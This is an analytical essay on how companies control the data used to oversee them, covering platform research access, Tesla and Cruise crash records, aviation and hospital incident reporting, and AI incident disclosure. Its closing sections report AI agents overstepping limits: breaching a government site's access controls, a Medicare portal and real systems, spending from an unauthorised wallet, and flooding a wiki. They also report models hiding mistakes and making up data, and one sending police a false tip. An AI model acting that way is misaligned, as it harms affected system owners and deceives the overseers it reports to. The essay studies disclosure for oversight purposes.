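Platforms have more control over the first route because the law does not clearly define public data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of what users see is available to researchers through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's equivalent. They set up one artificial account on Instagram and one on TikTok to follow political content before the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They collected more than 4,000 recommended posts during over 200 hours of automated swiping, then looked for the same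 posts in the official research tools.

Up to about half of the posts and up to 83% of the accompanying information were unavailable. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 pieces of data to an ordinary user's browser. A researcher could get 100 of them through the version of the Content Library built for programmers and 14 through the web version.

The audit has some limits. Two accounts can't represent everyone's feed, and the researchers ran their searches months after the Instagram posts appeared, so users may have deleted some by then. Meta's library does not allow searches by a post's web address, which made matching harder. Both companies have since changed what they make available. Even so, a researcher using only the official tools could not have known what was missing, whereas Bekavac and Mayer found out by collecting their own copy of what users saw.

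Platforms often forbid this kind of independent collection, and one has paid for it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the Act. According to Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the breaches included an unreliable advertising database, needless hurdles for researchers and terms that barred them from collecting public posts themselves. (The other breach concerned X's paid blue checkmarks.)

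X promised to fix the database, speed up applications and let eligible researchers collect public data. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X will submit the results. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient because the audit arrangements were insufficient, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

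The Commission has moved more slowly against Meta. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta denied breaking the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. On 30 November 2026 Meta avoided a fine in another part of the same case by agreeing, among other things, to let users report illegal content in two clicks. That settlement does not cover researchers' access, which remains unresolved, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026).

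Three days later, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. The Act requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year. Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in its first four reports, and the Commission noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged throughout.

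The finding, which Meta can still contest, could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission used complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators and Meta's answers to its formal requests for information, so it did not have to rely only on what it could find in the Ad Library. Its proposed remedies included advertiser verification, which Meta's playbook was meant to delay.

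## Crash data from Tesla and Cruise cars

Crash investigators can depend on a carmaker for data, much as Japanese regulators had to use Meta's own search system to look for scam ads. A car with driver assistance records its own crashes, and it may send the fullest record to the company whose software was steering.

### What a Tesla records and who can read it

After a crash, a Tesla's computer packages video and data from the car's systems into what the company calls a snapshot. The car sends it wirelessly to Tesla, whose system unpacks it and spreads the files across the company's servers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car was detecting and planning just before impact.

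Some data also stays in the car. An event data recorder keeps a few seconds of simpler information, such as speed and braking. Two computers hold more, one behind the central screen and one for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. But in the Florida case behind that court order, the highway patrol kept both computers for about five years without getting the snapshot out of them.

The carmaker is therefore under scrutiny, because its software may have caused the crash, and it also holds the best evidence. The logs don't quite fit the test for capture, since carmakers collect them mostly to develop their products and nobody introduced them as a check on the company. They become part of an oversight tool when a court or regulator demands them.

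### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, made such a demand in 2021 with its Standing General Order. Until then, carmakers reported deaths and injuries only quarterly and only when someone had alleged a defect, and the reports didn't identify cars with automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The order now names 106 manufacturers and operators.

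It covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash. For automated driving systems, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle needs a tow truck, and companies report many minor collisions monthly. Companies don't have to report near misses, although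 aviation has long collected voluntary reports of them. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The amendment in force since June 2025 gave companies more time to report crashes and less to report. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within one day, but NHTSA said its staff often didn't follow up for several days. Companies no longer file monthly reports confirming that they have nothing to report, and when a crash involves several companies, usually only one has to report it. NHTSA expects the annual paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

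Most of these cuts seem harmless, but a more serious one is that needing a tow no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. A car could steer into a barrier and need a tow, and the manufacturer would not have to report it if no airbag went off and nobody went to hospital. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) to continue the amended order for three years without further changes. It also plans to write the order into its regulations.

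Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the version of the automation system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, so companies cannot use these redactions to withhold evidence from the regulator, unlike New York's police, who delayed giving footage to complaint investigators. But readers of the public database may see a crash description edited by the company being monitored. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. That seems right, at least for the written account, which is often the best guide to how a crash unfolded. NHTSA replied that the law restricts what it can release and that it will keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

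A bigger weakness is that companies only have to report crashes they know about. NHTSA counts knowledge from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, but it doesn't require companies to look for crashes. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to send crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can monitor its cars to be required to identify crashes, but NHTSA kept its existing rule.

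This gives carmakers a reason to collect less crash data. A company whose cars immediately report every airbag deployment can look worse in the public figures than one that waits for owners to complain, even if its cars crash less often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this. It adds that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. There is no evidence that Ford limited its data to avoid reporting, and its case looks like failure rather than capture. But a carmaker that did want to control the measure could do so legally by leaving crash alerts out of its cars.

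### Switching off 0.8 seconds before impact

Suppose a Level 2 system is steering a car at 60 mph, and a truck has stopped ahead. The system switches off 0.8 seconds before impact, about 70 feet from the truck, and the crash sends a passenger to hospital.

The system steered for 29.2 of the 30 seconds before the crash, over nearly all of the last half mile, and disengaged 0.8 seconds before impact. Few drivers could look up, understand the danger and brake in that time. If a journalist asks whether the system was engaged at impact, the manufacturer can truthfully answer no, which makes the crash sound like the driver's mistake, but the answer is yes if NHTSA asks whether it was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash.

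It would help to know why the system switched off. The driver may have seen the truck and rightly braked hard, which disengaged the system. A shutdown by the software itself would be more worrying. In either case, "not engaged at impact" explains little about how the car came to be 70 feet from a stationary truck at 60 mph.

The 30-second window can also mislead. A driver who switches the system off 28 seconds before hitting a tree may have driven almost half a mile unaided, but the crash counts, so the number of reported crashes is not the number that the software caused. Crashes that follow a failed attempt to switch the system on also count, which is useful because the driver may wrongly believe that the car is steering.

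NHTSA defended the window in 2026, arguing that handing control back takes time and that drivers can be confused about who is in control. Overcounting is better than undercounting for a rule meant to help the agency decide what to investigate, because an investigator can dismiss the crash into the tree but may never hear about a crash that nobody reported.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

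Electrek (2025) reported that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a snapshot and received an acknowledgement. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. This design left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre, where one of the company's lawyers had arranged a meeting. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. This mattered because switching the computer on can start software updates, which put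 old data at risk.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla said it searched its index for entries for the car's computer and for the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 Tesla told the court it had already handed over all the log data it had.

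The plaintiffs could not search Tesla's servers to check. But the highway patrol still had the two computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to find out what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly and later said he would give exactly that advice if he wanted to destroy evidence.

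After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for him to examine the data himself. That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. In April 2025 Bloom decided there was not "sufficient evidence" of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

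Some of the evidence is hard to explain as a simple search failure. According to testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team, someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The testimony does not establish who did it or why, and Bloom knew far more about the case than the newspapers did. Tesla's control of the data delayed the plaintiffs by more than a year, but no one has proved a plan to hide it.

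Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, those distances gave less than two seconds and about 1.3 seconds of warning. Autopilot had also detected the stop sign, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

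Both could be right. A driver looking ahead would probably have noticed the end of the road well before the car was 170 feet from the Tahoe, and a system that detects a stop sign and a parked car could still do more than keep driving. Smith also told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such helpful evidence, but this is less persuasive because the plaintiffs produced the video first.

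In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that "Auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*). It called the dispute over the data irrelevant. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the jury provided a deterrent that the judge's order did not. In Tirole's terms, a custodian has little to lose by not searching very hard when hundreds of millions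 of dollars are at stake and it risks paying only the other side's recovery costs.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending.

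### When the logs blame the driver

On other occasions, Tesla has been "famously quick" to use customers' data from its servers to rebut claims against it, according to Gitlin (2025) in *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*. If Tesla released data selectively, one would expect it to release helpful logs quickly and awkward ones slowly. But Tesla says it has produced similar snapshots in other lawsuits, and one missing snapshot does not establish a pattern.

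The logs can also support Tesla's account. McGee admitted that he had looked away from the road, and the jury held him mainly responsible. In another Florida case, over a fatal crash in September 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board recovered five seconds of data from the car's event recorder. *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a flyingpenguin blog post very critical of Tesla, reports that the car had reached 90 mph on a 30 mph street and that the driver was accelerating to beat a yellow light. Because federal investigators recovered the data, nobody had to rely on Tesla's account of what it showed.

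But the family's claim in that case concerns how the car's underbody and battery pack react when they hit the road, not the car's speed. Five seconds of speed and pedal data can't settle that, but Tesla's own test records might. Electrek reported that in October 2025 Judge Michael Robinson found Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders in the case. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the company repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing, then supplied them in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

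Electrek later attributed Robinson's finding to Bloom, the judge in the Benavides case, who made no such finding. Robinson's case is therefore the stronger evidence of selective release. Tesla based its defence in that case on the data about the driver, while deliberately failing to hand over documents about the car.

### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also had the best recording of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver started the accident, but Cruise's software was at fault for the dragging, which the car's video showed.

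Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played the video, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let regulators watch the video and draw their own conclusions, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The firm criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

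California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. It then obtained the full footage, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written report under the Standing General Order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which goes well beyond what its own law firm had found.

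Cruise's written report is a clear case of selective release, because it described the collision but left out the part that reflected worst on the company's software. The meetings are harder to judge, because playing a complete video is a kind of disclosure. But an honest company would have told regulators what to look for, especially over a bad connection.

Cruise was caught because one agency knew what the recording showed and told another. In the Benavides case, the court could compel Tesla to produce the data, but that power achieved little while the company insisted it had none. The plaintiffs needed a second copy, and they got one only because the police had kept the parts and a hacker could read them.

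Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover it from a similar accident today. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. That is sensible, but keeping the car is of little use if only the manufacturer can read its computer.

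A better rule would require the car to keep its snapshot after uploading it, in a format that police and crash victims' experts can read. Drivers would need some protection, since prosecutors could use the same data to convict them. When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 for independent verification of crash reports, it replied that design requirements for cars were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that checking reports first would delay them. Neither objection applies to a separate rule on keeping the data. It would not be part of the reporting order, and companies could still report within five days because investigators could check the car's copy later.

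## Incident reports in aviation, hospitals and AI companies

Carmakers' crash reports don't cover near misses. A near miss may leave no trace except in the memories of the people involved, so aviation authorities and hospitals ask staff to write them down. Staff have less reason to do so if a manager or regulator can punish them for what they write.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no way to pass such warnings to one another, according to NASA (2021).

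The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. According to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA soon had NASA receive the reports because people would report more if they could stay anonymous. NASA does aviation research as well as space exploration, but it has no power to punish pilots. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA as a buffer between the people who report mistakes and the people who police them. The arrangement also keeps the FAA, which runs air traffic control, from holding complaints about its own work.

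Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask the reporter questions. NASA then stamps the strip and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. After that, it passes urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes its findings. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to enforce most flying rules. This is a strong use limit because NASA no longer has the names to hand over. In 2021 the FAA wrote that NASA had never breached confidentiality.

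Reporters also get some protection from penalties. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and a controller notices. The FAA can open a case and record a violation, because it learned of the mistake from the controller and not from her report. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove, with the stamped strip, that she sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It does not apply if the event shows that she isn't competent to fly.

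Some pilots file mainly to get this protection. That does no harm, since their reports can still warn other crews. In Tirole's terms, the waiver raises the reward for honesty, and deleting the names reduces the stake in keeping quiet.

Crimes and accidents get neither confidentiality nor a waiver. NASA asks people not to report either through the system, and gives hijacking and drug running as examples of crimes. If someone does, NASA forwards the report with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the federal accident investigators and the FAA. Without these exceptions, a crew could claim protection after a fatal accident by filing a form.

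The FAA reimburses NASA for the system's work, so NASA is not fully independent of the regulator. But NASA itself pays for the director, which NASA (2016) presents as a way to protect independence and confidentiality. AOPA, which now considers the system vital, says pilots were sceptical of it in the early years.

### "I'm going to Datix you"

Hospitals also ask staff to report mistakes and near misses, but the reports usually go to the hospital's own managers. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), many staff file them with software called Datix, and the name has become a verb. James Titcombe described in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, how staff used "I'll Datix you" as a threat in arguments with each other.

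Jonathan Hazan ran the company behind Datix, the incident-reporting software, from 2009 to 2015. In *I'm going to Datix you*, he describes staff making colleagues do what they want by threatening to report them. He says people also complain of getting into trouble for filing reports, particularly about short staffing. His evidence is mostly complaints on Twitter, so it can't show how common any of this is.

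In *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,148 reports from family doctors, community nurses and other primary care staff in England and Wales. They drew the reports at random from a sample weighted towards severe and recent incidents. They found that reporters blamed a person in 45% of the reports. Reporters blamed someone else in 42% and acknowledged any responsibility themselves in only 2%. A second analyst coded a tenth of the reports and largely agreed.

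In an American study, *When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive: "I've Been PSN-ed!"* (2020), three experts read 513 hospital reports from the first half of 2019, filed in a system called Patient Safety Net (PSN). They judged 25% punitive, meaning that the report seemed to blame an individual, and 7% unclear. Of the punitive reports, 38% concerned an employee's behaviour, compared with 2% of the others.

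Neither study measured threats, and blaming someone in a report isn't always wrong. In one of the British reports, a doctor had disconnected a terminally ill patient's supply of morphine and left him in pain for hours. The reporter called this "TOTALLY UNACCEPTABLE", which seems fair, but didn't mention whether the department was busy or whether anyone had trained the doctor to use the device. A hospital would need to know both to stop it happening again. Cooper and colleagues also found that reports were less likely to blame others when the incident had harmed the patient, apart from a small group of deaths. That would be odd if reporters were mainly trying to warn about dangerous colleagues. Many of them wrote their blaming reports because they expected a complaint, so self-protection probably explains much of the blame.

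Such threats also occur outside Britain. A participant in *Barriers to implementing patient safety incident reporting and learning guidelines*, an interview study in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, had seen hospital departments "threaten each other" with incident reports.

A nurse who threatens a colleague with a report is misusing the system, but she hasn't captured it, because managers control it. In *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a study of seven hospitals, one health worker wrote that a senior executive had ordered her to stop recording unsafe workloads. A support worker at one of the hospitals said that colleagues could file complaints about her, but she couldn't reply because she didn't know how to use a computer. Nurses told the nursing publisher RCNi, for its analysis *Datix abuse*, that managers often ignore or downgrade their reports,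 including those about staffing.

If these accounts are accurate, the executive's order is an example of capture through control of what gets recorded. Patients rely on incident reports to reveal unsafe care, but the hospital benefits when they omit short-staffed shifts. However, each account comes from only one side, and a manager may sometimes downgrade a report because the incident really was minor.

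Managers at the health authority in Calgary, Canada, were reprimanding staff who reported incidents. As a partial remedy, the authority changed its Datix system to hide reporters' identities from managers and set up a central department for investigations. Together, these changes did inside the organisation roughly what NASA does for aviation incident reports. Hazan says they gave staff the confidence to report, though he offers no figures.

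### Does fear stop people reporting?

Jeffrey, Samuel and colleagues (2021), in *The Perceptions and Experience of Surgical Trainees Related to Patient Safety Improvement*, interviewed 612 trainee surgeons, just over half of all UK trainees at that stage. Of these, 509 had seen or been involved in a near miss, but only 81 had ever reported a safety risk or incident. At least 428 of those 509 (84%) had therefore never filed a report.

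The trainees' attitudes help explain this. Most (87.6%) saw a report as negative or seriously negative and said this would discourage them from making one. Those who had filed reports said colleagues often used reports to assign blame or "punish" people, for instance over cancelled operations. Reporting also often required a hospital desktop computer, and only nine of the 81 who had filed reports had received a meaningful reply. Even a busy trainee who didn't fear blame might reasonably conclude that reporting was a waste of time.

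The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, surveys about 50,000 trainees a year and lets them raise safety concerns. In 2014 it received 404 comments, down 85% from 2,746 the year before. The Independent's *Junior doctors still lack the confidence to whistle-blow* linked the fall to a warning that the regulator could not guarantee anonymity. The General Medical Council (2014) attributed part of the fall to changes in how trainees submitted a concern, including more guidance on what information it needed, and said it could now act on a larger share of the comments. Because the warning and these changes came together, it is unclear how much of the fall was due to fear of being identified.

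People may also fear a process that is fairer than they think. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers at one NHS trust and watched five meetings where staff reviewed incidents and deaths. Junior doctors worried about becoming scapegoats, and four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee convicted of manslaughter after a child died in her care. Yet at the meetings, staff left out names and looked for organisational causes, though knowing that researchers were watching may have influenced them. No junior doctor attended either of the trust-wide meetings, so the most anxious people had little chance to see how the process worked.

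The software does not inevitably lead to blame either. In *Staff perceptions of patient safety in the NHS ambulance services*, ambulance staff said that fear of punishment had declined and reports had increased considerably after their trusts introduced Datix along with other reforms.

### Where AI incident data comes from

AI has no equivalent of the NASA system. Information about AI incidents comes from public databases, company disclosures and legally required reports.

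| Source | What goes in | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news stories | None | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | News stories sorted by software | None | Anyone |
| Company disclosures | Whatever the developer chooses | None | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; the public gets anonymous annual summaries from 2027 |
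| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | A state office that will publish annual reports |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and national authorities |

Editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, review submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. In a typical entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated note explains that the event counts as an incident because the model had deleted files and whole databases without consent.

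Developers can't keep an event out of these databases once a newspaper has covered it. But journalists rarely see what happens while a company is training or testing a model, so the public depends on the developer to report those incidents.

The legal duties cover events inside the companies, but only a narrow range of them. California's law, for example, applies if a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. It also applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law would probably not cover an agent that breaks into a website and hurts nobody.

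The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but a developer that takes three months to notice an incident can still report it on time. NHTSA's crash reporting order has the same weakness.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not told the public.

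According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI had signed the EU code, but the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category. The company said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such behaviour.

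OpenAI published its first six reports under the new rules on 16 September. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the reports described models that hid mistakes, made up data or acted without permission during training and testing. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

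By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four newest cases, all from June, until August or September. In one of the two cases it marked "critical", a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model's written reasoning beforehand contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

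The page is more than public relations, because its reports include information that embarrasses OpenAI. In the hospital data case, for example, the company disclosed that the automated grader had marked some of the resulting answers correct. Such details help outsiders understand why a model might learn to break rules, and no law clearly required OpenAI to publish them.

The delays are harder to judge, because they combine slow detection with slow disclosure. OpenAI's monitoring failed if it took until September to notice an incident from June. But if the company noticed in June and kept quiet until September, it controlled the timing of the disclosure, and people may have trusted its agents in the meantime because they didn't know about the incident. If Reuters is right, the wiki incident was at least partly a case of slow disclosure. A useful disclosure would always give the dates when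 the incident happened, when the company noticed it, and when the affected party and the public each learned of it.

In the Australian case, the date that matters most is when the affected party was told. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Whatever the reason for the delay, Australian officials could not check their own system for damage during those months. A company might reasonably want to finish investigating before it publishes anything, but that is a poor reason not to warn the owner of a breached system.

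Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its own Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, although Anthropic could have blamed the configuration mistake alone.

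In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal tests. In July, in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. "Minimal" is probably a fair description of the total harm, but Anthropic chose the word, and the police were more upset than it suggests.

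### Why the less watchful developer looks safer

Suppose two AI developers each have 100 incidents in a year. Developer A monitors its models closely, detects 90 and reports 60. Developer B monitors very little, detects 20 and reports 10.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 90 | 20 |
| Filed | 60 | 10 |
| Share of detected incidents filed | 67% | 50% |

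The two had the same number of incidents, but B noticed fewer of them and reported a smaller share of those it noticed, so anyone who compares the reports will conclude that B is six times safer. If B improves its monitoring next year, detects 80 incidents and still files half of them, its count will rise from 10 to 40, and newspapers might well report that its incidents had quadrupled.

The same problem may already affect OpenAI's figures. In response to its incidents, the company extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, which should turn up more cases even if its models behave no worse. Hospitals have had the problem for longer. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital reporting systems detect only 10% of adverse events, and Jeffrey and colleagues point to evidence that more reporting is a sign of a strong safety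 culture.

An outside reviewer could estimate the true number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. The reviewer searches the developer's logs independently and compares the results with the developer's own list of detected incidents. If the developer found *n*₁ incidents, the reviewer found *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the reviewer finds 20 incidents at each company. Company A's list of 90 incidents includes 18 of them, so the estimated total is 90 × 20 / 18 = 100. Company B's list of 20 includes only four of them, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 4 = 100. Both estimates are correct, even though the reviewer found only a fifth of the incidents at each company.

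This works only if the two searches are independent. If the reviewer uses the same kind of monitor as the company, both will tend to miss the same subtle incidents, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The reviewer also needs the logs and the unpublished list, which developers are unlikely to hand over unless a contract or law requires it. Even a correct total would need to be adjusted for how much each company's models do, just as crash counts are adjusted for mileage.

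### How a company could capture an incident database

The easiest way to avoid reporting awkward events is to set or interpret the reporting threshold so that they fall below it. The wiki incident didn't clearly fit the EU code, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI deliberately relied on this gap. OpenAI had published a framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law (OpenAI, 2026). A company can comply fully with both and still leave a lot undisclosed.

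A developer could also classify a model's failure as the user's mistake. The OECD's note on the deleted databases attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting the user's instructions and permissions. The developer might write instead that the user had given an agent access to a live database without a backup. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a regulator who received only the developer's report would see only the second description. For AI incident reports, this is still a guess, and Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity tests counts against it.

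That AI developers will cite low incident counts as proof of safety is also a prediction, but an easy one to make, because people in hospitals already expect others to read counts this way. A respondent in *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*, a study in South Africa's Western Cape, worried that a facility that reported more incidents would look worse. California's annual summaries will leave out company names, which should stop outsiders from ranking developers by their counts, though a developer with a low count could still announce it.

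The evidence for delay is stronger. The wiki and Medicare cases show that outsiders can wait weeks or months to hear of an incident, and Reuters' reporting suggests that OpenAI chose at least some of the delay. The evidence that managers discourage reports comes from hospitals, but it would be surprising if this didn't happen at AI companies too, because an engineer who finds an incident a week before a big release has much the same problem as a nurse who wants to record an understaffed shift.

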